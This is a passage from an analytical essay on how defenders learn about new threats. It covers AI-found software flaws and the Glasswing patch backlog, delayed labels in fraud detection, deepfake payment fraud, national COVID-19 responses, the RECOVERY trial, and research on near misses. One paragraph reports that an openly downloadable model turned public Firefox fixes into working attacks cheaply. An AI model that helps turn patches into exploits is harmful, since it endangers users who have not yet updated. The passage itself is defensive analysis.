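- Mandiant's average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation was 63 days in 2018–19, 5 days in 2023 and minus 7 days in the latest report. The negative figure means that, on average, exploitation began a week before there was a patch to install.
- Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its entry on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 days in 2025.
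- Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, used the broader list kept by his employer, the security firm VulnCheck, and found a fall from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

The last two medians probably differ so much because a broad list includes old flaws that attackers start using years after publication. Garrity also found a change in the other direction, as the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Defenders therefore still have some time to patch most exploited flaws, although on average they had none in Mandiant's cases.

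### AI-found flaws and Project Glasswing

In 2026 AI made software flaws much easier to find. Garrity found that the public catalogue of flaws gained 45% more new entries in the first half of the year than in the previous six months. By 9 November the year's total had reached 93,450, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

Anthropic had tried to give defenders a lead before this happened. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026), which let selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software for flaws. The aim was to find and fix as many as possible before attackers had models of similar ability. On 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had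 found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity. In June, Anthropic extended the offer to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Organisations that control their own code were able to use the lead. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker model. Companies using a different Anthropic tool, built on a model already on sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says the patching went faster than in its work with open-source software because the companies were fixing their own code.

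Open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain, has fared worse. Anthropic scans such projects itself and reports what it finds to their maintainers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) has published newer ones:

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
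|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived. The pool of candidate flaws was much larger, at 37,966, and no outside expert had checked most of them.

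Many of the unpatched flaws may not matter much. External security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, but that figure includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, and Anthropic sent 3,225 other reports without that review. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had by November confirmed six of 34 published reports as low-severity flaws and rejected 19, each of which still took up a volunteer's time.

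VulnCheck, which sells data on flaws, reports a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them added since September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeats the 217 figure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traces the discrepancy to two different tallies. Anthropic's itemised ledger lists 217 findings as fixed, while its dashboard counts 629 for which maintainers have released a patch. The dashboard's count has risen by 208 since September, from 421, while the ledger's has risen by 15. Neither tally includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft repaired in their own products, so the public figures understate what the project achieved.

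People are the bottleneck. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and by May some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Paid engineers can add capacity. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the software company Red Hat had repaired 400 open-source flaws through the project by October, which is substantial compared with 629 but small compared with the backlog.

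Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so defenders have to get the fix to users before attackers exploit the flaw. Firefox's source code is public, so attackers can see a repair before users receive it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Attackers are learning from the defence, as Afghan insurgents did from metal detectors, and AI has made this cheap. Finding flaws first therefore does little for defenders who take weeks to deliver the repair.

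Attackers did not immediately exploit the flood of flaws. Garrity counted roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in comparable earlier periods. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, likewise concluded that most AI-enabled attacks in those months added to existing methods rather than replacing them. But exploitation often comes to light long after a flaw is published, and the pressure on defenders grew in the autumn. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in late October, known as "Black October", and cites a report that emergency responders were overstretched.

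Attackers exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws Anthropic discovered, which VulnCheck treats as a sign that the danger was overstated. But the number would also be this low if defenders had repaired the dangerous flaws in time. Nobody knows which flaws attackers would otherwise have found, so the figure cannot settle whether Glasswing prevented attacks. The repair figures are more informative. Early access gave organisations that could fix and ship their own software a usable lead of some months, while it mainly gave many volunteer projects a longer list of known problems.

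### Why a new fraud is hard to learn

An analyst who captures a worm can take it apart and see what it does. But a fraudulent payment often looks like a genuine one, and a bank may learn of the fraud only when a customer reads a statement and complains. Fraud-detection models need payments confirmed as fraudulent or genuine to learn a new scheme.

Faster labels are worth most against fraud schemes that don't last long. Suppose a scheme takes 500 payments a day at an average of £200, or £100,000 a day, and the fraudsters abandon it after 40 days. If labels take 30 days to arrive, the fraudsters have taken £3 million before the bank has its first confirmed examples. If the bank can then immediately stop 80% of the payments, it saves £800,000 of a possible £4 million, because only ten days of the scheme remain. If labels took 10 days instead, the bank would save £2.4 million with the same model.

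Blocking payments creates a second problem, because a blocked payment produces no loss for anyone to report and the bank may not find out whether it was fraudulent. Asking the customer works fairly well for stolen cards, but badly when a fraudster has persuaded the customer to make the payment, because the customer will insist that it is genuine. If the bank retrains its model only on payments it allowed, the model gradually gets worse at detecting the schemes it is blocking.

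One remedy is to let through a few suspicious payments, chosen at random. If a rule blocks 1,000 payments a day and the bank releases 1% of them, it has 300 test cases after a month. If half prove fraudulent at £200 each, the bank loses £30,000 and can estimate the rule's accuracy to within about six percentage points. It must still wait to learn which of the most recent payments were fraudulent, and it must be willing to let some thefts happen.

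Fraudsters get feedback much sooner. They see within seconds whether a payment went through, and can change the amount, the merchant or the story they tell the victim while the bank is still collecting labels for the old version of the fraud.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied delayed labels using more than 75 million card transactions made over three years. In the kind of system they describe, investigators contact cardholders about the few transactions that look riskiest each day and get labels quickly. Labels for all other transactions come later, after customers have had time to dispute charges. The researchers trained one model on the investigators' recent labels and another on the delayed ones, then combined their scores. This gave more accurate alerts than training a single model on all the labels, probably because the many old labels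 outweigh the few that show what fraudsters are doing now. However, investigators only check payments that the existing system flags as suspicious, so labels for any scheme it misses still come only after customers complain.

### A first encounter with deepfake fraud

In early 2024 a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK and asked for a secret transaction. According to the Hong Kong police, the worker at first suspected phishing. The worker put the doubt aside after a video call because the other people on it looked and sounded like colleagues. They were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations that the fraudsters had apparently made from existing recordings. The worker sent HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers and discovered the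 fraud only after checking with head office.

The worker noticed that something was wrong and tried to check, but the check relied on faces and voices being hard to fake. A call to head office on a known number would have exposed the fraud without anyone having to understand deepfakes, much as renaming the compiler stopped the 1988 worm. The method was not entirely new, since in 2019 the insurer Euler Hermes had described a case in which a caller obtained €220,000 from a British energy company, apparently by using an AI-generated imitation of a chief executive's voice. Sector bodies that share threat information can circulate such cases, but the warning has to reach the person who makes the payment.

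AI may also help banks catch frauds of this kind. In its May update, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Anthropic does not say what revealed the fraud or how many genuine payments the model flagged, so the case shows only that such help is possible.

### Making banks pay for what they miss

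Arup lost its money to authorised push payment fraud, in which the fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money. Because the victim approves the payment, banks long had a weaker duty to refund it than they had for stolen-card payments. Since 7 October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most individual victims, up to £85,000 per claim and normally within five business days. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, so banks now have a financial reason to detect fraudsters' accounts, which they previously lost little by overlooking. Claims also give both banks examples of payments labelled as confirmed fraud.

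The rule has succeeded in compensating victims. The regulator found that firms returned 86% of the money lost in eligible cases during the first three months. Its effect on the amount of fraud is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that cases fell by 20% in 2024 and losses by only 2%, to about £451 million, but the rule was not yet in force for most of that year. In the first half of 2025, the first full half-year under the rule, cases were 8% lower than a year earlier and losses were 12% higher, at £257.5 million.

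Those changes imply that the average loss per case rose by about a fifth. Banks may have become better at stopping small, routine scams while fraudsters moved to larger ones, such as fake investments. The figures would look similar if fraudsters had shifted for reasons unrelated to the rule. The rule took effect across the whole country at once, so there is no unaffected group of British banks for comparison.

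## Why did some countries respond faster to COVID-19 than others?

A bank that is slow to notice a new fraud loses money roughly in proportion to the delay. Delay costs a health authority more, because the people a new virus infects go on to infect others. If cases double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by

2^(d/T)

A 12-day delay means 16 times as many cases if cases double every three days (four doublings), but only four times as many if they double every six days.

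Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that cases in Europe's unchecked outbreaks doubled about every three days. Most early publications gave five to seven days, so early planners had reason to expect slower growth. The paper also found that at least nine days usually passed between infection and admission to hospital, so cases could grow eightfold before anyone could see whether a measure had worked. This is roughly what happened in the UK after 13 March 2020, when the government told people with symptoms to stay at home. A government that waits to see the effect of each measure before adding another risks the same growth each time.

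Prompt testing lets governments respond to changes in infections sooner. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulated a government that tightens or relaxes restrictions according to case counts. When the counts were two days old instead of 14, total cases were 80% lower and restrictions were slightly lighter on average.

### South Korea after MERS

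South Korea had learned about slow testing in 2015, when a single traveller brought in Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a more lethal relative of COVID-19. According to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*, 186 people caught it, 44% of them in hospitals, and 38 died. At first only the national disease agency ran tests. Another 17 local-government laboratories began testing on 30 May, five commercial ones on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, according to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*. By then new cases were already falling. The government also kept the names of affected hospitals secret for more than two weeks, so people did not know which ones to avoid.

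The health ministry's review of the outbreak concluded that tracing, isolation and quarantine had ended it, without any new drug. The National Assembly then added an article on disclosing information during epidemics to the infectious disease law, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*. *Comparison of the efficacy of COVID-19 responses in South Korea* reports that the government also created an emergency procedure for approving tests, moved testing to regional laboratories, made an exception to privacy law for epidemics and hired more epidemic investigators. It also reports that major hospitals built isolation rooms in their emergency departments and that medical staff trained on outbreak scenarios.

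South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. By 31 January, 18 public laboratories had test kits, as *Policy Review and Modeling Analysis of Mitigation Measures for Coronavirus Disease Epidemic* reports. Regulators approved the first commercial kit in the first week of February, and *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management* puts the country's capacity at more than 15,000 tests a day before the end of the month. An outbreak centred on a church in Daegu pushed new cases to about 900 a day at the end of February, but they fell to around 100 a day by mid-March. By 27 March, investigators had traced 59,073 contacts of 5,706 patients, about ten per patient. Two weeks earlier, Britain had stopped testing most people with symptoms unless they needed hospital care.

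### Taiwan and the United Kingdom

The outbreak that shaped Taiwan's approach to epidemics was severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2003. Taiwan had 668 probable cases and 181 deaths, according to *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19*. On 31 December 2019, the day China reported 27 cases of an unidentified pneumonia, Taiwan began health checks on flights from Wuhan. From 5 January, it screened for 26 viruses in recent travellers from Wuhan who had symptoms, according to *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies*. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* reports that Taiwan's disease agency was developing test kits by then.

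Taiwan took these steps before anyone had established how easily the virus spread between people. They were cheap, so Taiwan would have lost little if the report from Wuhan had been a false alarm. More expensive measures followed as the evidence grew. Taiwan opened a central command centre on 20 January and on 7 February banned foreign travellers who had recently been in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao, according to *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation*. It never imposed a national lockdown. By 6 June, it had recorded 440 cases and seven deaths, Hwang, Lin and colleagues (2020) report in *How Taiwan prevented the outbreak of COVID-19*.

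The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The national plan assumed influenza, as did Exercise Cygnus, a pandemic rehearsal held in 2016. The Global Health Security Index had ranked the UK second of 195 countries for preparedness in October 2019, behind the United States and ahead of South Korea in ninth place.

The UK Covid Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, covered the government's decisions. The Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month". The Cabinet did not meet during that month's school holiday, and the prime minister chaired no meetings of the emergency committee, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. The lockdown began on 23 March. Hallett said starting it a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, according to RTHK's *UK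 Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025). The Inquiry also found that earlier voluntary measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*.

The 48% is a model estimate, and it is lower than a simple calculation would give. If cases had been doubling every three days, acting seven days earlier would have prevented about 80% of the deaths. A 48% reduction corresponds to roughly one doubling in that week. The most likely reason for the difference is that people began avoiding each other after the government advised it on 16 March, which slowed the epidemic before the lockdown.

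### Did the earlier outbreaks make the difference?

The best evidence that earlier outbreaks helped countries respond faster to COVID-19 comes from the specific changes that followed them. After MERS, South Korea created a procedure for approving test kits quickly and changed the law so that investigators could use phone records. The responses to MERS and SARS both fit the pattern that Johnson and Madin found in American security policy, in which large reforms follow disasters. The outbreaks caused enough fear to prompt legal changes, but the countries could survive them.

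Even so, not all Korean doctors were satisfied with the preparations. *COVID-19 in South Korea* notes that the country had not built the specialised hospitals it needed, and that many experts thought the reforms were inadequate.

Experience of an earlier outbreak was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good response. Canada had more than 40 deaths from SARS but still recorded over 8,000 from COVID-19 by the end of June 2020. New Zealand, which had almost no SARS, recorded 22 over the same period. The UK government did not learn enough from its mistakes in the first wave, a failure the country's Covid-19 Inquiry called "inexcusable", according to Outlook India's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*.

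Geography helps explain the success of Taiwan and New Zealand, which are islands, and South Korea, whose only land border is closed. But Britain is also an island, and it responded slowly. Border control matters more than being an island, but it cannot explain the success of both Taiwan and South Korea, because South Korea did not ban arrivals from China. South Koreans were also already used to wearing masks against dust and air pollution, a habit unrelated to MERS.

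Policy during the outbreak may also explain some of the difference. *Early centralized isolation strategy for all confirmed cases of COVID-19* compared countries over the 100 days after their tenth case. In countries that isolated every confirmed patient in dedicated facilities, cases doubled ten times or fewer, compared with 14 times in the United States. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of isolation, because a country can find a bed for every patient only while it has few patients.

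Evidence is mixed on whether countries with higher preparedness scores fared better against COVID-19. In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found no meaningful link between the scores and rates of infection or death among the infected up to September 2021. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and, especially, one another. In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had helped produce the Global Health Security Index, adjusted for the age of each population and for uncounted deaths and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, although the United States did much worse than would be expected from its score.

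Both analyses cover many months of the pandemic, so neither directly tests how fast governments reacted in the first weeks. Trust is also an incomplete explanation, since South Koreans' confidence in their government before 2020 was moderate at best. The index mostly measured whether a country had laboratories, plans and trained staff, and could not measure whether ministers would use them in time. Earlier outbreaks probably helped South Korea and Taiwan by leaving them with ready-to-use procedures and officials who were quick to believe the threat was real.

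### The RECOVERY trial

The UK was slow to restrict contact, but it found out which treatments worked faster than any other country. In early March 2020, doctors had no drug proven to prevent COVID-19 deaths. Researchers at Oxford University wrote the plan for a trial called RECOVERY in two days and enrolled the first patient on 19 March, nine days after they began. By 3 April, 132 hospitals had joined (Knowlson and Torgerson, 2020, *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*). By 8 June, the trial had enrolled 11,303 patients.

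The trial was fast because its designers left out much of the usual procedure. BioPharma Dive reports that the first protocol ran to 22 pages, less than a tenth as long as the protocol for an American trial of the drug remdesivir. Staff entered a few details online, and a computer randomly assigned the patient to usual care or one of several drugs. Staff completed one more form when the patient left hospital or died, or after 28 days. The main outcome was death, which is hard to misjudge even when everyone knows who received the drug. All the drugs shared one comparison group, and the researchers could add or drop a drug without starting a new trial.

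Britain also had the right institutions. James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform* credits both a research network that had already placed nurses in NHS hospitals and a letter from the four chief medical officers urging doctors, where possible, to use unproven treatments only within trials. The country's capacity to respond therefore varied greatly between institutions, which a single national score does not show.

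On 5 June the researchers stopped enrolling patients to receive hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were already prescribing for COVID-19. Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) found that 27.0% of the 1,561 patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 who received usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but the result ruled out any large benefit.

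Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, did reduce deaths. Many treatment guidelines had advised against steroids for COVID-19. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020) compared 2,104 patients who received dexamethasone with 4,321 who did not:

| Breathing support at the start | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
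| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

The drug helped the sickest patients most and may have harmed those who needed no oxygen. The researchers announced the result on 16 June, less than 100 days after they first drafted the protocol, and the NHS adopted the treatment the same day.

A small trial would probably have missed dexamethasone's benefit. *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* (Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues, 2022) examined 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020 and found a median planned size of 180 patients. At the death rates RECOVERY found, a trial of that size would average about 21 deaths among 90 patients given dexamethasone and 23 among 90 given usual care. Chance typically shifts that difference by about six deaths either way, so roughly three in ten such trials would show more deaths among patients on the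 drug. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* calculates that when 20% of untreated patients die, a trial needs 906 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cuts deaths by a quarter.

Researchers can sometimes pool small trials, but many of the early ones were hard to combine because they measured different outcomes. The trials also competed for patients. A Chinese trial, reported in *Hydroxychloroquine in patients with mainly mild to moderate coronavirus disease 2019*, ended with 150 patients and an inconclusive result, partly because so many others were recruiting at the same time. Hutchinson and colleagues judged only 30% of the trials they could fully assess to be informative, but they required that neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug, a strict standard that RECOVERY would have failed.

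RECOVERY could have been faster still. It enrolled about 15% of COVID-19 patients in UK hospitals, and the share at individual hospitals ranged from 3% to 80%. Knowlson and Torgerson estimate that the dexamethasone result saved about 260 lives in its first month, and that enrolling half of all eligible patients would have produced an answer by 9 April and saved about 2,880 more. The 2,880 figure is too high. Patients enrolled up to 1 April would not have completed 28 days of follow-up until the end of the month, after the worst of the first wave. But faster enrolment would still have saved more lives, because each week without an answer affects many more patients at the peak of an epidemic than later on.

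Far fewer hospital patients were dying by the summer of 2020, but changes in treatment appear to explain only part of the fall. Docherty and colleagues (*The Lancet Respiratory Medicine*, 2021) followed nearly 64,000 patients in UK hospitals. The share who died fell from 32.3% between 9 March and 26 April to 16.4% between 15 June and 2 August. They attributed about 22% of the reduction to changes in breathing support and steroid use, and about 10% to later patients being less ill. The rest remained unexplained, though less crowded hospitals may have contributed. The steroid dexamethasone cannot explain the improvement during the spring, because the RECOVERY trial did not announce its result until mid-June.

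### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 governments endorsed the 100 Days Mission, a goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The UK was the first to approve a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine, 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The RECOVERY trial produced a treatment result in under 100 days, but it had the advantage of testing a drug hospitals already stocked.

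The mission is still a goal. In August 2026, the Brown University Pandemic Center joined the vaccine coalition CEPI and the research institute RAND Europe in proposing ways for defence and health agencies to work on it together (Brown University Pandemic Center, *Report Release*, 2026). Cullinan found that many world leaders had little interest in such preparation (*As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*, 2026). The UN General Assembly did adopt a declaration on preparedness in October, with only three votes against (Cullinan, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*, 2026). Later that month, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to fund preparedness as national security (Sassmannshausen, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders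 Urge*, 2026).

Even a vaccine in 100 days would come too late for a country that did nothing else. If cases doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in 100 days, enough in principle to turn one case into more than eight billion. Testing, tracing and isolation have to slow the virus until a vaccine arrives, which makes early detection at least as valuable as a faster vaccine. WHO (2026) has set a target for every country to be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours by 2030.

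### A virus does not read the plan

A virus adapts to defences, but only through mutation and selection. In 2021 the RECOVERY trial found that a pair of laboratory-made antibodies from Regeneron helped some patients. The Omicron variant spread at the end of that year, and its mutations made those antibodies largely ineffective. Dexamethasone remained useful for longer because it acts on the patient's immune response, which the virus's mutations do not directly change.

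Health authorities can publish their test designs, trial results and plans without helping a virus, because it cannot respond to what they publish. Conficker's author, by contrast, released a new version of the worm four days after the defenders announced their working group.

Trials are also easier to interpret when the opponent is a virus. RECOVERY could compare treated and untreated patients because treating some patients did not redirect the virus to the others. But if a company protects a random half of its computers with a new security tool, an intruder who notices may attack the other half instead. The tool will then appear to work even if the company suffers as many break-ins as before.

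## How much can be learned from rare events and near misses?

The RECOVERY trial could tell a useful drug from a useless one because thousands of patients had the same disease. Defenders against rare disasters have far less evidence. Suppose an organisation has carried out a risky operation 300 times without a disaster. If the risk were 1% each time, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a disaster, so the record barely rules out a risk of 1%.

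People who judge risks from their own experience often do worse than that calculation. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* notes that when people choose repeatedly between a safe option and a gamble, they act as if outcomes with less than a 20% chance were rarer than they are. Small samples probably explain part of this. Someone who tries a gamble ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 5% of the time. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) points out that if airlines learn mainly from accidents, they have less to learn from as accidents become rarer.

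### Samples of one or fewer

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations learn from few events. An organisation can study each event in more detail, collect near misses, or simulate events that did not happen.

Studying an event in detail helps because it contains many smaller events. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, a commission reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Defenders likewise learned several separate lessons from the 1988 worm, but they learned much more about that outbreak than about how the next one would differ.

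Near misses are more common than disasters. If one near miss in 50 ends in disaster, an organisation that records 25 near misses a year can expect a disaster about every two years, even if it has not had one yet. But an organisation that has had no disasters cannot measure this rate itself, so it has to use a figure from elsewhere or guess.

Simulation starts from a real event and changes part of it. NHS managers could, for example, estimate how many hospitals the WannaCry worm would have reached without its kill switch. They can run as many simulations as they like, but the results depend on their assumptions about how the worm spreads.

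March and colleagues warn that an organisation can agree on an interpretation of history that is wrong. It needs some agreement before it can act, but when events are rare, little happens to contradict a mistaken account. British planners agreed that the next pandemic would be influenza, which made their preparations more consistent but did not make the assumption more likely to be true. Asking several people to explain the same event separately is a partial safeguard, because it shows how many explanations fit the evidence.

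### Do organisations learn more from failure?

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit, using each one's past successes and failures to predict whether its next launch would fail. They concluded that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. Even if this is right, it may not apply to organisations that can hide their mistakes, because launch failures are conspicuous and hard to conceal (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

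Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that the standard method can indicate learning where there is none. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. They then ran the usual regression, which predicts failure from the numbers of past successes and past failures. In their example, each past failure appeared to cut the risk of another by about three percentage points, a statistically significant result even though the risk was only 1% to begin with.

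For a smaller example, suppose a rocket has the same chance of failing on every launch and happens to fail on launches 8, 21 and 30.

1. Group the launches by the number of earlier failures. Launches 1 to 8 have none, launches 9 to 21 have one, and launches 22 to 30 have two.
2. Each group consists of successes followed by a single failure, because a failure is what ends the group.
3. Within each group, the failure therefore comes when the rocket has the most successes behind it. Among launches with the same number of past failures, more successes seem to mean more risk.
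4. Successes keep accumulating, so the predicted risk ought to keep rising, but the true risk is constant. The regression can fit both facts only if each failure lowers the predicted risk again. That drop looks like a lesson learned.

Strictly, this argument applies only to a regression that gives each group its own baseline. The standard version assumes each extra failure has the same effect, but it behaved similarly in the simulations.

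The running totals also distort the significance test. An unlucky run of failures stays in the total permanently, but the usual test is valid only if the effects of chance fade. With random data, Bennett and Snyder found apparently significant results about half the time instead of the expected 5%, and even millions of observations did not help. The linked estimates for the Afghan provinces raised a similar problem.

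They next studied American liver transplants. In the standard regression, covering 41,704 operations at 99 centres, each death within a day of surgery appeared to cut the risk to a later patient by 0.17 percentage points. When they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent benefit was twice as large.

Their alternative method counts only the failures among a fixed number of recent attempts. It showed no learning in random data and recovered the learning they had built into other simulated data. Applied to about 111,600 real transplants, it gave no direct evidence of learning. After a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was about 0.8 percentage points more likely to die within a day; the average risk was 1.1%. Earlier deaths among the previous ten operations generally made no difference.

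This method could easily miss slow learning. Transplants at a centre were on average about nine days apart, so ten transplants cover roughly three months, and a hospital may need longer to change a procedure. A temporary problem such as a staff shortage could also cause two deaths close together and hide anything the centre learned from the first. Centres may also learn from one another's failures, which a comparison within each centre would not show.

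Bennett and Snyder's simulations seriously weaken the claim that failure teaches more than success, because the artefact pushes estimates in that direction. They did not reanalyse the rocket launches, though, and they acknowledge that other studies use controls that may reduce the problem. Nor do they claim that organisations never learn from failure. One earlier result is harder to explain by the artefact. Bennett and Snyder note that Staats and Gino (2013) used the same two totals for heart surgeons and found nearly the opposite, with individual surgeons doing better after their own successes and worse after their own failures.

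Organisations may learn little from their failures because staff who expect blame have a reason to keep quiet. Amy Edmondson, whose work Bennett and Snyder cite, asked executives what share of their organisations' failures was truly blameworthy. They usually said 2% to 5%, but estimated that their organisations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. These figures are guesses, but they fit Edmondson's research with Anita Tucker, which found that hospitals were not learning from the problems their nurses met every day.

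Case histories such as South Korea's testing reforms after MERS are better evidence that organisations can learn from failure, because the link between the failure and the reform doesn't depend on a regression. But they don't show how often organisations do so.

### What organisations forget

Forgetting matters more when events are rare, because more time passes before anyone needs the lesson again. South Korea had five years between MERS and COVID-19, and Taiwan had 17 between SARS and COVID-19. If an organisation loses 10% of what it knows each year, it keeps 59% after five years and 17% after 17 years. If it loses 25% a year, it keeps 24% after five years and less than 1% after 17 years.

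Taiwan's quick response suggests that assuming lessons are lost at a constant rate is too simple. Laws and command structures can last for decades with little attention, while skills fade without practice. Madsen and Desai found that lessons from failure fade more slowly than lessons from success, which would make sense if failures lead to more redesigns and written rules. But their estimate of forgetting also relies on running totals of past launches, so this finding is in doubt too.

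Individuals forget too. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites some evidence that a recent near miss makes farmers more alert to danger but that the effect can fade.

### When a near miss makes people less careful

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by chance. Insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights before a piece fatally damaged Columbia. Tinsley, who studies how people judge risk, writes that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. Near misses may seem more useful as warnings in hindsight than they were, because investigators search for earlier signs after a disaster but seldom count similar events that led to nothing.

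Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people interpret near misses. In their first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure. An organisation that judges managers this way gives them little reason to ask what nearly went wrong.

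In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one version, students planned the daily operations of a vehicle whose wheels might be damaged, and were paid according to the results. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same failure data but gave only one group an added paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

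Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people with near-miss information were less likely to buy flood insurance. According to Newswise, both the general public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters showed this effect, and both groups were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose someone has no idea how often a certain kind of storm causes damage, and begins by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Her estimate of the chance of damage falls from 50% to 33% after one harmless storm, and to 10% after eight. But a near miss is also evidence that dangerous situations occur, so she should raise her estimate of how often they do. Someone who already knows the chance of damage has no reason to lower her estimate of it after a harmless storm.

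Researchers can use coin tosses to tell the mistake apart from sensible learning, because everybody knows the odds. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants predicted five tosses and then bet on getting at least a chosen number of the next five right. The payment for a winning bet doubled with each extra correct prediction, from 25 cents for none to $8 for all five. Betting on three has the highest average payoff, $1, whatever happened before. But participants who had been lucky in the first round made riskier bets in the second.

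How people see a near miss can change how they respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, with participants who had different amounts of real expertise. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

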